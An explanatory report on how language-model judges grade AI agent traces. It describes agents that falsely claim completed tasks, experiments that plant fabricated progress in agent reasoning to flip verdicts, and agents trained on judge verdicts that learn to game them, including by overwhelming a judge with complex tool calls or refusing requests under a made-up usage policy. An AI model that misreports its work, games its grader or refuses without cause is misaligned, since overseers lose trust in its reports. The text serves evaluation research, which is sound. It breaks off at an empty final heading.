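# Judging AI agents from their traces: coherent accounts and recorded evidence

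## What an agent trace contains and how it is graded

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it look up and change records, click through websites or run code. It works through a task in many steps, and the software around it keeps an ordered record of the run, called a trace (or trajectory in many papers). Having people read thousands of traces costs more than most developers will pay, so developers often use a second language model to read each trace and judge whether the run succeeded. But the agent wrote much of what this judge reads, and it can give a coherent account of work it never did. Researchers have begun to test how often judges pass such runs.

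### One run, line by line

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives an example in which an airline's AI agent tells a customer that it has updated the reservation and refunded $686. The airline's database has no record of this.

Advani quotes only the closing line, so the steps before it have to come from elsewhere. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, list the tools of a simulated airline, and Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-bench*, print a policy under which a customer who moves to a cheaper cabin gets the difference back. With those parts, and with made-up fares, the run could have gone like this:

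| Line | Type | Content | Part of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observation | The customer gives her user and reservation numbers, asks to move from business to economy on the same flight, and wants the difference back on her card | Customer's words |
| 2 | Reasoning | The agent notes that it needs the fare she paid | Narration |
| 3 | Action | Call to `get_reservation_details` | Event log |
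| 4 | Observation | Result: business, one passenger, $1,012 paid by credit card | Event log |
| 5 | Action | Call to `search_direct_flight` for the route and date | Event log |
| 6 | Observation | Result: economy seats free at $326 | Event log |
| 7 | Action | Call to `calculate` with 1012 − 326 | Event log |
| 8 | Observation | Result: 686 | Event log |
| 9 | Action | Message that sets out the change and the refund and asks for a yes | Narration |
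| 10 | Observation | The customer agrees | Customer's words |
| 11 | Reasoning | The agent notes that she has confirmed and that the change has gone through | Narration |
| 12 | Action | Closing message: "your reservation has been successfully updated, refund of $686 processed to your card" | Narration |

Narration is everything the agent writes about its own work. The event log is the surrounding software's record of tool calls, their arguments, and their results. The environment state, which here is the state of the airline's database after the conversation ends, is not part of the trace.

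The labels in the second column follow *Gaming the Judge* (2026), a study of judges for web agents. It represents a trace of K steps as a sequence of triples, T = ((o₁, c₁, a₁), …, (o_K, c_K, a_K)), each containing an observation, a piece of reasoning and an action, and defines the judge as a function that maps T to success or failure. This scheme doesn't match the split between narration and log exactly, because a message to the customer is also an action. To handle this, *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) divides an agent's actions into reading, writing and communicating, of which only writing changes the environment.

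The refund run contains no write. A call to `update_reservation_flights` should appear between lines 10 and 11, and its absence is the only evidence against line 12. The number 686 appears at line 8 of the log, but only as the result of a subtraction, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for a refund.

A log entry can also be a mere claim. In AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps, many agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" into a status field. When an agent writes "success", the software's record proves only that the agent made that claim.

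A judge usually sees an edited version of the trace. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) give their judge the actions, tool results, user replies, some counters and the final answer, but withhold the true outcome and the correct end state. Long traces have to be cut further. When Advani prepared traces for text classifiers, he kept 200 characters of each tool argument and 300 of each result, so an error message further down would have been lost. For agents that work on a screen, the trace can run to hundreds of screenshots.

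### What a single "success" score merges

Someone who marks a run as a success may mean any of three things: that the agent's account is coherent, that the log supports it, or that the task was done. In the refund run, the account is coherent: the agent looks up the fare, finds the cheaper one, subtracts, asks, receives a yes and confirms. The log supports this account as far as line 10, but the customer is still booked in business class and no refund is on the way. Advani calls such a run a false success, meaning a failed run in which the agent claims completion. False successes made up 3% of the failures in one simulated setting and about three quarters of those he could classify in another.

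Now change the ending. At line 11 the agent notes that it can't make the change, calls `transfer_to_human_agents` and tells the customer so. The account is still coherent and the log now bears it out, but the task remains undone. This is an honest failure. (The line between the two isn't always sharp. About a fifth of the failed customer-service runs that Advani sorted fell into neither group, because the closing message mixed claims with hedges or contained no clear sign of either.)

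In another version, the agent skips lines 9 and 10, changes the cabin without asking, and truthfully reports the change and the refund. The answer to all three questions is yes, but the airline's policy requires the agent to list the details and obtain explicit confirmation before changing the booking. Cao and colleagues call this a corrupt success, meaning the agent reaches the right end state but breaks the rules along the way. Yao and colleagues concede that their own scoring passes such runs, and give the similar example of an agent that issues a return the customer never confirmed.

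Conversely, an agent might make the correct tool call and then describe it so clumsily that a reader doubts it did anything. A grader who relies on that description will fail the run even though the customer got her refund.

### Who grades, and what each grader can see

An outcome check is a program that inspects the environment state or runs tests. In τ-bench, it compares the final database with a single goal database, and for some tasks it also searches the agent's messages for required strings, such as a price. Nothing else the agent wrote affects the score. The refund run fails because the reservation still reads "business". To make such a simple check work, Yao and colleagues had to word each customer's instructions so that only one final database was possible, and they ran every retail task more than 40 times to find tasks with faulty annotations. Even with this preparation, outcome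 checks sometimes score runs incorrectly.

A transcript judge is a language model that reads the trace but has no access to the environment. It could reach the right verdict on the refund run, because the log contains no write. But it has to notice that the write is missing, even though the log ends with a confident statement that everything went well.

What a judge can detect also depends on how much of the trace it receives. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk and showed a judge only the request and the final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge's input was identical to that of the clean run and no judge could have told the two apart.

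A tool-using judge (called agent-as-a-judge in papers) can also query the environment, run code or open files before it answers. One call to `get_reservation_details` would settle the refund case, but only if the database has not changed since the agent finished and the judge has access to it.

A human expert usually reads the same trace as the transcript judge but knows the domain better, such as which refunds the airline allows. Yao and colleagues note that agents outside benchmarks may need two kinds of human grader: end users to say whether the problem is solved, and domain experts to say whether the agent followed the rules. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), an evaluation of agents that operate a computer, says that so many projects use language models instead because human grading is expensive. It assesses which subgoal each step serves and whether the step makes progress, in runs of hundreds of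 steps.

Judges are also used when an outcome check would have nothing to compare the result with. Nobody has written a goal database for the customer who contacts an airline this afternoon, and an open-ended research task may have no single correct end state. Quinn and colleagues add that in deployment the environment is the production system, so a grader must not issue a refund or place an order just to check the agent's work. This rules out probes that write to the system, but the refund run can be checked with a look-up, which changes nothing. In cases like that one, the grader needs the operator's permission to read the records and a specification of what they should contain.

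### The measures

Suppose a judge grades 100 runs, of which 40 failed and 60 succeeded. It passes 10 of the failed runs, so its false-pass rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. It fails 6 of the successful ones, which gives a false-fail rate of 6 out of 60, or 10%. The denominators matter. The judge passed 64 runs in all, and the share of those passes that are wrong is about 16%, which is a different quantity from the false-pass rate and depends on how many runs failed to begin with. (*Gaming the Judge* calls the false-pass rate the false positive rate.)

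A false success occurs when an agent fails but claims to have succeeded, and a false pass occurs when a grader marks a failed run as a success. Quinn and colleagues consider a false pass much worse than a grader's other error, the false fail, because a false pass lets a broken agent ship, while a false fail leads to a retry. That seems clearly true for the airline's customer.

Either rate can mislead on its own. On the four fault types that left the reply unchanged, Mohammadi's judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the corresponding clean runs at exactly the same rates, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones.

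Many judges give a confidence with each verdict, and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) uses it. Advani converts each answer into a failure score, so 90% confidence that the task was completed becomes 0.1, and 90% confidence that it wasn't becomes 0.9. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. For example, if two failed runs score 0.8 and 0.3 and two successful runs score 0.4 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and anything lower means the judge tends to give successful runs higher failure scores than failed ones. Since AUROC depends only on order, a judge can score well on it and still pass nearly every failed run if its cut-off is in the wrong place.

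Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two graders beyond what chance would produce. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. The correction is needed because raw agreement can be high even when a grader ignores the evidence. If 80 of 100 runs failed, a grader that marks every run as failed is right 80% of the time but has a kappa of 0. Advani used word patterns to label 200 failed runs as false successes or honest failures, then had them labelled by hand. The two sets of labels agreed on 91.5% of the runs, for a kappa of 0.86. GPT-5, given the same definitions, agreed with the human labels on 83.5% of the runs, for a kappa of 0.71.

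### The test environments

In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer of a shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks), and the agent serves that customer under a written policy. The customer sees only the agent's messages, not its tool calls.

τ²-bench keeps both domains and adds telecom support, where the simulated customer also has tools, such as the airplane-mode switch on a mock phone. Barres and colleagues generated 2,285 telecom tasks and selected 114 for the benchmark. Success in telecom depends on assertions about the final state, for instance that the phone has service again.

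AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Spotify and Venmo, which agents operate by writing code. It has 457 programming interfaces, about 100 simulated users and 750 tasks, according to *ProST* (2025), a paper on training small models that uses AppWorld as a testbed. Unit tests check what has changed in the apps' databases.

*WebArena* (2023) consists of 812 tasks on self-hosted websites, including a shop, a forum and a map service. *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026), a paper on a browser agent, explains the two ways of scoring them. If the task is to find information, a program compares the agent's answer with a reference answer, sometimes using a language model to allow for differences in wording. If the task is to change something, a program inspects the final website or database.

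SWE-bench tests whether agents can resolve issues reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, by running each proposed patch against a test suite. The agent's own summary of its patch does not affect the score. The full set has 2,294 tasks, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), and SWE-bench Verified is a smaller set screened by human reviewers.

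## Why a coherent account could pass without evidence

There is a simple argument for expecting judges to pass runs like the airline refund. It has three premises:

1. The agent writes the narration, so the narration is testimony from the party whose work the judge is grading.
2. On most runs, this testimony agrees with the outcome.
3. Taking a verdict from the narration is much less work than taking one from the event log.

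If these conditions hold, a judge that relies on the agent's narration will be right on most runs and wrong on those where the narration doesn't match the outcome. An agent can produce such a mismatch without intending to deceive, simply by mistaking an unfinished step for a finished one.

Advani counted 616 false successes among 9,876 customer-service runs. A judge that believed every claim of completion would have passed at least those 616, or about 36% of the 1,730 runs that failed. A developer who spot-checked the judge on a random sample of all runs might still be satisfied, because false successes made up only about one run in sixteen.

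### What a confident closing is worth

In a made-up example, an agent ends 95% of its successful runs and 45% of its failed runs with a confident closing message. If 800 of 1,000 runs on easy tasks succeed, the confident closings come from 760 successes and 90 failures, so a run with such a closing has an 89% chance (760 out of 850) of being a success. If only 300 of 1,000 runs on hard tasks succeed, the confident closings come from 285 successes and 315 failures, and the chance falls to 48% (285 out of 600).

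The closing message can be word for word the same in both cases. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds of success by 0.95/0.45, or about 2.1, so the final odds depend on the odds beforehand. A judge that passes every confident closing would agree with the true outcome on 87% of the easy runs and 67% of the hard ones, with a false-pass rate of 45% on both. A developer who validates a judge on easy tasks may therefore overestimate how well it will do on hard ones.

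The invented 45% is close to the rates Advani found in the airline and retail domains, where 45% and 48% of failures were false successes. If the rate were 3%, as in telecom, an agent that closed confidently on a hard task would have a 93% chance of having succeeded, and believing the agent would be a reasonable policy.

### From verdicts to success rates

Developers mostly use verdicts in bulk, to estimate how often an agent succeeds. Let p be the agent's true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) the share of successful runs that the judge passes, and FPR the false-pass rate. Passes come from successes at a rate of p × TPR and from failures at a rate of (1 − p) × FPR, so the observed pass rate is

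q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) uses the same sum for programs that accept or reject candidate answers. Suppose two hypothetical agents each succeed 40% of the time, and the judge passes 90% of each agent's successes. They differ only in how they describe their failures.

| | Plain narrator | Confident narrator |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 40% | 40% |
| False-pass rate | 0.15 | 0.40 |
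| Passes from successful runs | 36% | 36% |
| Passes from failed runs | 9% | 24% |
| Observed pass rate | 45% | 60% |
| Share of passes that are false | 20% | 40% |

To score 60% without changing its wording, the plain narrator would have to raise its true success rate from 40% to 60%. Each extra percentage point of true success raises the observed rate by only TPR − FPR, here 0.75 points. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic graders, cites a language model that checked answers to maths problems with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. For that grader the difference is about 0.5, so the score would show only about half of any real improvement. The survey concludes that model-based graders lean towards accepting answers, although it also cites one that had 2% false positives and rejected 39% of correct answers.

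*Gaming the Judge* describes a real pair of agents much like the invented ones. Both ran on the same model and attempted 50 web tasks. The researchers told one agent to report problems faithfully and the other to use confident language and play problems down. Their true success rates were nearly identical, but two judges overestimated the confident agent's rate by 19.6 and 22.9 points. The instructions could also have changed what the agents did, so the researchers then rewrote the reasoning in finished traces and left the actions unchanged.

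### Selecting and training on verdicts

A developer might keep only the runs that passed, for example to train the next agent. In the invented case, 20% of the plain narrator's kept runs would be false passes, and 40% of the confident one's. The share of false passes is much higher on harder tasks. If the plain narrator succeeds on 5% of its attempts, then 100 attempts would produce 4.5 correct passes and about 14 false ones, so roughly three quarters of the kept runs would be failures.

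*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves that in mathematical reasoning, when a model gets only one pass in N attempts, the expected probability that this pass is false rises with N. Human experts rechecked a sample of passed answers and found the same trend. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) had reported this trend for code. If a false pass does enough harm relative to the value of a correct solution, the best number of attempts is zero.

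Training also changes the agent. In reinforcement learning, the agent produces many runs, the judge scores them, and each update makes the behaviour in the passed runs more frequent. If failed runs with confident closings pass more often than failed runs with plain ones, the agent will learn to close its failures confidently. In the Bayes example, the share of failed runs with confident closings would rise from 45% towards 95%. At 95%, a confident closing would multiply the odds of success by one, leaving the judge's estimate unchanged.

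This is an instance of Goodhart's law, best known in the form that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it", as quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019). Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025).

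David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished several mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and the one they call causal fits best here. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates it with answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so length correlates with quality, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, an agent may sound confident because the task went well, but making it sound confident won't improve its results.

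Only some judging errors have this effect. Gupta and Joshi find that random errors mostly slow learning, but a model can learn to exploit an error tied to a feature of its own output. In one experiment, a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and training cut the model's real success rate from 85.6% to 0.6%. When such a feature led to wrong acceptance only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. This weakens the argument somewhat, since a confident closing doesn't always work either.

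Agents already produce confident closings constantly, and how often a model produces a kind of answer can affect which flaw in a judge it learns to exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on maths problems, with rewards coming only from a language-model judge. They multiplied how often the model produced each kind of worthless answer by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the model came to exploit the judge, it first exploited the kind with the highest product. It did so only on hard problems, where genuine successes were rare. The researchers had planted these answers in the model's earlier training, so the experiment shows which flaw a model exploits first, but not how often it would find one unaided.

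A developer could not tell from the scores alone that more of an agent's passes were false. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse a fixed grader that never rejects a correct response. They show that true success falls while the pass rate rises whenever the loss from a growing share of false passes exceeds the gain from more passes. For example, if the confident narrator went from 60% passes, 40% of them false, to 70% passes, 55% of them false, its score would rise by ten points while its correct passes fell from 36% of runs to about 32%. They also prove that the training record (the prompts, the responses and the grader's verdicts) would look the same whether or not some of the accepted responses were wrong. The developer therefore needs information about correctness from another source, such as an audit of some passed responses.

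Developers already use judges' verdicts to train agents that operate screens, and *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of that work, lists keeping judges reliable under sustained training as an open problem. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents in changing environments, documents a case of an agent exploiting its judge. The agent was trained with a grader that included a language-model judge, and it learned to fill its tool calls with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and produced false passes. The material that swayed the judge was in the event log itself, in tool-call arguments the agent had written.

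Selection can have the same effect without any change to the model's weights. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser rewrote another model's prompt so that every explanation opened with boilerplate full of keywords the judge favoured. The judge then gave higher scores, although the boilerplate added no substance.

A more capable judge may still be deceived, just in a different way. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models to please judges and then had a stronger judge grade the results. When the training judges gave a score directly, their scores rose while the stronger judge's scores eventually fell. When the training judges reasoned first, the stronger judge's scores rose too, but inspection showed that the models had learned to deceive it by refusing the request, citing a made-up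 usage policy, and adding their own assessment that the refusal was appropriate.

### Earlier findings on judges of single replies

Researchers suspected that language-model judges reward presentation before such judges were used on agents. From 2023 onwards, researchers who had language models compare two replies to the same question found that the models often favoured the longer, more fluent or more polished one. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) lists later studies in which judges raised scores after appeals to authority and lowered them for expressions of uncertainty, which would penalise an agent that honestly reported its doubts.

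More recent results on length are mixed. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including models current in April 2026, using only one set of grading instructions. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length of two replies and the judge's choice was below 0.011. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used pairs in which one reply was an expanded version of the other. Three judges clearly favoured the expanded version, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude favoured the shorter one. The expanded pairs are the better test of padding, because in ordinary pairs the longer reply may also differ in quality. Some judges still favour long answers, but this is no longer true of judges in general.

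*BabelJudge* (2026) argues that these biases carry over to agent traces, and proposes testing for one of them by padding a trace with extra steps and counting how often the judge prefers the padded version. The carry-over is plausible but doesn't necessarily follow, because fluency is arguably part of an essay's quality, while the customer who wanted a refund has no use for a well-written closing message.

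### What narration is good for

A judge that ignored the agent's narration would throw away a lot of information. In 753 of Advani's 1,730 failed runs (44%), the agent acknowledged that it hadn't finished the task, so a judge could correctly fail most of these runs without opening the log.

In the invented figures, 55% of failed runs lack a confident closing, compared with 5% of successful ones, which makes its absence 11 times as likely after a failure. Without a confident closing, the chance of success falls from 80% to 27% on the easy tasks, and from 30% to 4% on the hard ones. A sensible judge would therefore give a lot of weight to admissions and little to claims of success. But if a developer trains the agent on such a judge's verdicts, the agent loses reward whenever it makes an honest admission, and it may stop making them.

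Narration also helps a judge understand the log. In one trace from *Gaming the Judge*, the agent types a phrase into element 1604 of a web page, and its reasoning identifies that element as the search box. The study's attempts to make judges more resistant to false reasoning often lowered recall, meaning the judges passed fewer of the runs that had succeeded.

### Two explanations and their predictions

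If a judge passes the refund run, one explanation is that it gives the account too much weight. In that case, the judge would pass the run even if the evidence against it were easy to see. *Gaming the Judge* draws an analogy to truth bias, the human tendency to accept plain statements as true, and to the way people find fluent explanations more credible. It does not claim that judges have human psychology.

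The rival explanation is that the judge fails to find or interpret the evidence, which in the refund run is a missing write. Such a judge would make mistakes however the agent described its work.

The two explanations predict different results when researchers change what the judge receives:

| Change | If the judge overweights the account | If the judge fails to find or interpret the evidence |
|---|---|---|
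| Rewrite the narration and keep the events fixed | Many verdicts flip, including on runs the judge had correctly failed | Few verdicts flip, and false passes occur under any wording |
| Remove the narration | False passes drop sharply, because the log remains | Little changes, or the judge does worse without a guide to the log |
| Give the judge tools | The judge may find the contrary record and still pass the run | False passes drop wherever a simple look-up settles the matter |

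The explanations can also combine. A judge that can't make sense of the log may rely on the narration instead, and then rewriting the narration would change its verdicts even though the root problem is how it reads the evidence. To separate the two, an experimenter has to vary how easy the evidence is to find. If the judge still believes a confident account when the log ends in a plain error message, difficulty finding the evidence is not a good explanation.

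Judges that use tools can fail in further ways, which Brown and colleagues sort into three types. In over-trust, the judge investigates and reaches the right conclusion, then defers to a misleading claim. In hallucination, it invents support for that claim. In under-investigation, it stops at the first sign of agreement. The first explanation predicts over-trust. Under-investigation is compatible with both explanations, since a persuasive account can itself lead a judge to stop looking. The misleading claim in their experiments was a note from a supposed expert reviewer, which may carry more authority than an agent's own report.

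Advani's results don't fit neatly in either column. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of his judges rated completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher when the agent claimed success than when it admitted failure, whatever had happened. This suggests that the judges relied on the agent's account. Yet the best judge's AUROC at telling false successes from true ones rose only from 0.58 to 0.64 when he removed the closing message, and to 0.61 when he removed all of the agent's text and left only the log.

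Advani concludes that judges "do not lack information, they fail to use it", because the best judge scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, no better than when the closing message was removed. It scored 0.58 with the plain prompt, so the specification may have helped a little, but with only about 200 runs in the comparison, differences of this size could be noise.

His AppWorld test further complicates the first explanation. The judges in that test saw only a list of calls, with no narration, and they took long, complex sequences as a sign that the agent had finished. A confident account may be just one of several convenient cues that judges use instead of checking what changed.

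## Experiments that change what the trace says or what it records

An experimenter can test whether a judge relies on the agent's account by rewriting only the narration in a finished trace and asking for a second verdict. The clicks, screenshots and final state stay the same, so the correct verdict does too. If the judge's verdict changes, either the new narration changed it or the judge is unstable and might have given a different verdict on the original trace as well. Repeating the call with the original trace shows how often the verdict changes without any edit.

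The 50-task pilot in *Gaming the Judge* didn't have this control, because each agent produced its own runs. Two judges overrated the confident agent by about 20 points. But an agent told to treat every surprise as minor may also click on different things and fail in ways that are harder to spot, so even a judge that ignored the narration might have overrated it. The sample was also small, so 20 points is only about ten runs.

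### Rewriting the account

For the main experiment, the researchers used 800 traces of agents attempting 659 web tasks, such as booking, shopping and filling in forms. They took 300 from AgentRewardBench, a collection of traces with experts' verdicts, and produced the other 500 with agents built on Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Llama-405B. They instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to replace every piece of reasoning cᵢ in each trace with new text c̃ᵢ, using only what the agent could have known at that step. They left the observations oᵢ and actions aᵢ unchanged.

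Two of the five kinds of rewriting changed only the tone, making the agent sound either confident and capable or slow and careful. The other three added content in which the agent claimed progress that had not happened, blamed invented problems with the website, or redefined the task so that its actions seemed to fit. Nine models then judged the traces using the task, the reasoning, the actions and the screenshots.

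The main measure is the judgment flip rate. For a judge J and a kind of rewriting s, it is

JFR(J, s) = Pr[ J(T̃ₛ) = success | J(T) = failure ],

where T is the original trace and T̃ₛ the rewritten one. In words, it is the share of the runs the judge first failed that it passes after the rewriting.

This is not the same as the rise in the false-pass rate, because the denominators differ. GPT-4o passed 29% of the failed runs when it saw the original reasoning, and its flip rate under invented progress was 41.8%. Flipping 41.8% of the remaining 71% would add about 30 points to the false-pass rate. The actual rise was 27 points, so GPT-4o must also have switched a few verdicts the other way. It ended up passing more than half of the failed runs. (The paper's abstract speaks of increases of "up to 90%", which is a relative figure: 27 points is a little over 90% of 29.)

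Invented progress raised the false-pass rate by 20 to 30 points on GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. Changes of tone typically raised it by 5 to 10 points, and the careful tone had the least effect. This suggests that the increases did not come from rewriting alone, because the same model wrote all the rewritten versions, including the careful one.

The judges differed a lot. The last column of this table gives the rise when the prompt warned the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning blindly.

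| Judge | False-pass rate with original reasoning | Rise under invented progress, in points | Rise with a warning, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6% | 7.5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 7.5 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 27 | 18 |
| Pixtral-12B | 42% | 36 | 32 |

A developer could not have predicted these differences from the judges' overall scores on ordinary traces. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.855 and GLM-4.1V scored 0.857 on F1, which combines precision and recall. Yet GLM-4.1V started with twice Claude Sonnet 4's false-pass rate, and its rate rose by at least 20 points under invented progress.

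The labels for the 500 new traces are a weak point. GPT-5 supplied them, and the researchers trusted it because it agreed perfectly with one human annotator on 50 runs. But the precision and recall they report for Claude Sonnet 4 on those 50 runs are arithmetically possible only if the annotator found two or four successes, whereas the published rates for the full set imply 440 successes in 800 runs. Agreement on so few successes is weak evidence that GPT-5 recognises them reliably. Any errors it makes might also make GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, which come from the same company and had the lowest false-pass rates, look more accurate than they are.

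Errors in GPT-5's labels matter less for the question of whether the text caused the judge to change its verdict. If GPT-5 wrongly labelled a successful run as a failure, a flip to "success" would be a correction, but the judge would still have changed its verdict because of text that contained no new evidence.

### The wrong check-in date

The paper opens with an agent that has to find a hot-spring package in Beppu, Japan, from March 30 to April 2, 2025, with breakfast and dinner. At the third step, the agent clicks on March 31. Its original reasoning is that it needs to select March 30. In the rewritten version, the agent says it has selected March 30 and the system has confirmed the date.

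Later the agent clicks on April 1 for check-out, which is also wrong, and the rewritten text describes both dates as set for a three-night stay. The agent applies the breakfast and dinner filters, picks a twin room at ¥15,325 a night and stops. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the original run a failure because of the March 31 click. With the rewritten text, it judged the run a success and wrote that the agent had applied the required filters and found a package for the requested stay.

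The evidence against the rewritten account is a single click, recorded right beside the sentence that contradicts it, and the judge had already found it once. So for this run, at least, difficulty in finding the evidence is a poor explanation. (The original reasoning didn't match the click either. It stated an intention, though, while the rewritten text claimed a result.)

Other flips are less clear-cut. One agent had to list cruises through the Suez Canal and their durations, and found none. The rewritten reasoning called the search exhaustive, and Gemini 2.5 Flash took this as proof that there were no such cruises to list. But the rewriting also removed the agent's admissions, page after page, that it had found nothing relevant. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of adding a false claim from that of deleting honest ones.

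A confident tone alone could lead a judge to pass a failed run. One agent was asked for the highest price paid for a high-rise apartment in San Francisco's Mission Bay in 2021. It found a $1.08 billion sale, realised that the building was an office complex, and ended by asking the user whether to continue. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the judge, passed the run once the reasoning was rewritten to sound confident, although the agent had never answered the question.

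To test whether the judges had trouble reading screenshots, the researchers gave GPT-4o written captions instead of images. With captions, invented progress raised its false-pass rate by 17.5 points, compared with 27.3 points with images. This reduction of about a third suggests that both explanations from the previous section are partly right: the judge has some trouble reading the evidence, and it also gives the account too much weight.

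### Warnings, rubrics and more computation

The warning told the judge to base its verdict on the actions and screenshots. As the table shows, the warning removed more than half of the rise for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, a third for GPT-4o and almost none for Pixtral-12B. The researchers also tried a rubric, in which the judge lists the key points the task requires and then checks each one. This helped some judges, but less consistently than the warning did. With either remedy, several judges' false-pass rates still rose by ten points or more.

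More computation helped a little. The researchers had judges grade each trace up to 32 times and take a majority vote, or reason for longer before answering. Under invented progress, the increase in the share of failed runs that GPT-4o passed fell from about 93% with four votes to 84% with 32. The paper doesn't make the unit clear, but these must be relative increases, since GPT-4o already passed 29% of failed runs and could not have passed another 93%. On that base, the 28 extra votes reduced the increase from roughly 27 percentage points to 25. With the confident tone, they reduced the relative increase from 23% to 15%.

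Claude Sonnet 4 did better when its reasoning budget grew from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The increase under invented progress fell from 36% to 22%, and the increase under a confident tone fell from 23% to 12%, but the model lost some of this improvement at even larger budgets.

Voting can only remove errors that differ from one reading to the next. Mohammadi checked this on his simulated support desk, where a judge that voted three times missed 42 replies containing a false promise. In 32 of those replies, the judge missed the promise on all three votes.

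The remedies also made judges mark more successful runs as failures. Strong warnings, or removing the reasoning, cut the flip rate by up to 30–40% in relative terms but lowered recall by 10 to 20 points. On the study's 440 successes, a ten-point loss means 44 more of them marked as failures. For GPT-4o, the warning's nine-point benefit on 360 failures means about 32 fewer false passes. That benefit assumes that every failed run comes with a fabricated account. If only some do, the warning prevents fewer false passes but still fails as many good runs.

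*Gaming the Judge* interprets this as the judges becoming stricter about what they passed without getting better at telling real progress from invented progress. Removing the original, honest reasoning lowered recall by up to 13 points and barely improved precision, which supports this interpretation.

A developer who worries mainly about false passes might still accept the trade-off. That depends on how often the agent's account is false, which an experiment with fabricated text can't measure.

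### Newer judges, and what agents write themselves

All nine judges date from 2024 or 2025. The most similar test of newer models concerns robots. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, showed three judges up to 12 frames of a robot handling objects and asked whether the task was moving towards its goal or away from it. They then showed the same frames with one added line of text. They call this line an execution log, but they invented it and it records no event, so it is narration as this report uses the term.

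On clips where the robot was losing progress, Zhao and Yang used a line saying it was making progress. They also tried a neutral line of similar length, about how the camera had recorded the frames, and repeated the original call with no line. They counted only clips that the judge had got right both forwards and in reverse, so the judge was less likely to have been guessing from something other than the motion.

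| Judge | Clips | Flipped by the false progress line | Flipped by the neutral line | Flipped on a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95 | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 74 | 17 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 32 | 0 | 5 |

A neutral line about camera settings flipped nearly half as many of Gemini's verdicts as the false claim did, so a raw flip rate would have overstated the claim's effect on Gemini. On the 56 clips that all three judges got right, Gemini's flip rate was less than two points higher with the false claim than with the neutral line, while the gap for GPT-6.1 Sol was still 21 points. The judges ran with little or no reasoning and with low-detail images, which may have made them rely more on the text.

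Zhao and Yang also simulated an agent that learns which claims change a verdict. For each task, they had another model write eight different claims that the robot had finished, and they kept the first one that flipped the verdict. Counting only flips confirmed by a second call, these claims overturned 37 of Qwen's 73 correct verdicts, compared with 7 for unrelated lines about the software. The claims did not overturn Gemini's verdicts at a detectable rate.

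A warning worked much better here than it had for the older judges. When Zhao and Yang told GPT-6.1 Sol that the line might be inaccurate, the flips fell from 32 to 1. The warning had a familiar drawback with Gemini, which also stopped benefiting from accurate lines. Zhao and Yang also summarise an experiment by Xu on judges of generated video. Supportive traces led open-weight Qwen judges to accept most near misses, but had little effect on the GPT and Claude judges on single clips. How easily a judge is swayed evidently varies by model and setting, and newer models can still be swayed.

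In all of these experiments, the misleading text was deliberately misleading. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) tested text that agents had written of their own accord. Judges assessed coding agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified, and Li randomized whether they also saw the agent's final message. If judges give such messages too much credit, they should accept more failed patches when they see them, but Li found no detectable effect on any of the three judges.

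There are two plausible reasons for this. The judge could read the patch itself, which is far more direct evidence than a sequence of screenshots. And if coding agents sound satisfied with nearly every patch, a satisfied message gives the judge no information, as in the Bayes example. Neither condition would protect a judge in every setting. But the 20 to 30 points from *Gaming the Judge* apply to accounts that someone has falsified at every step, and this result is a good reason not to take them as an estimate of how much ordinary narration inflates scores.

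### Damaging the record

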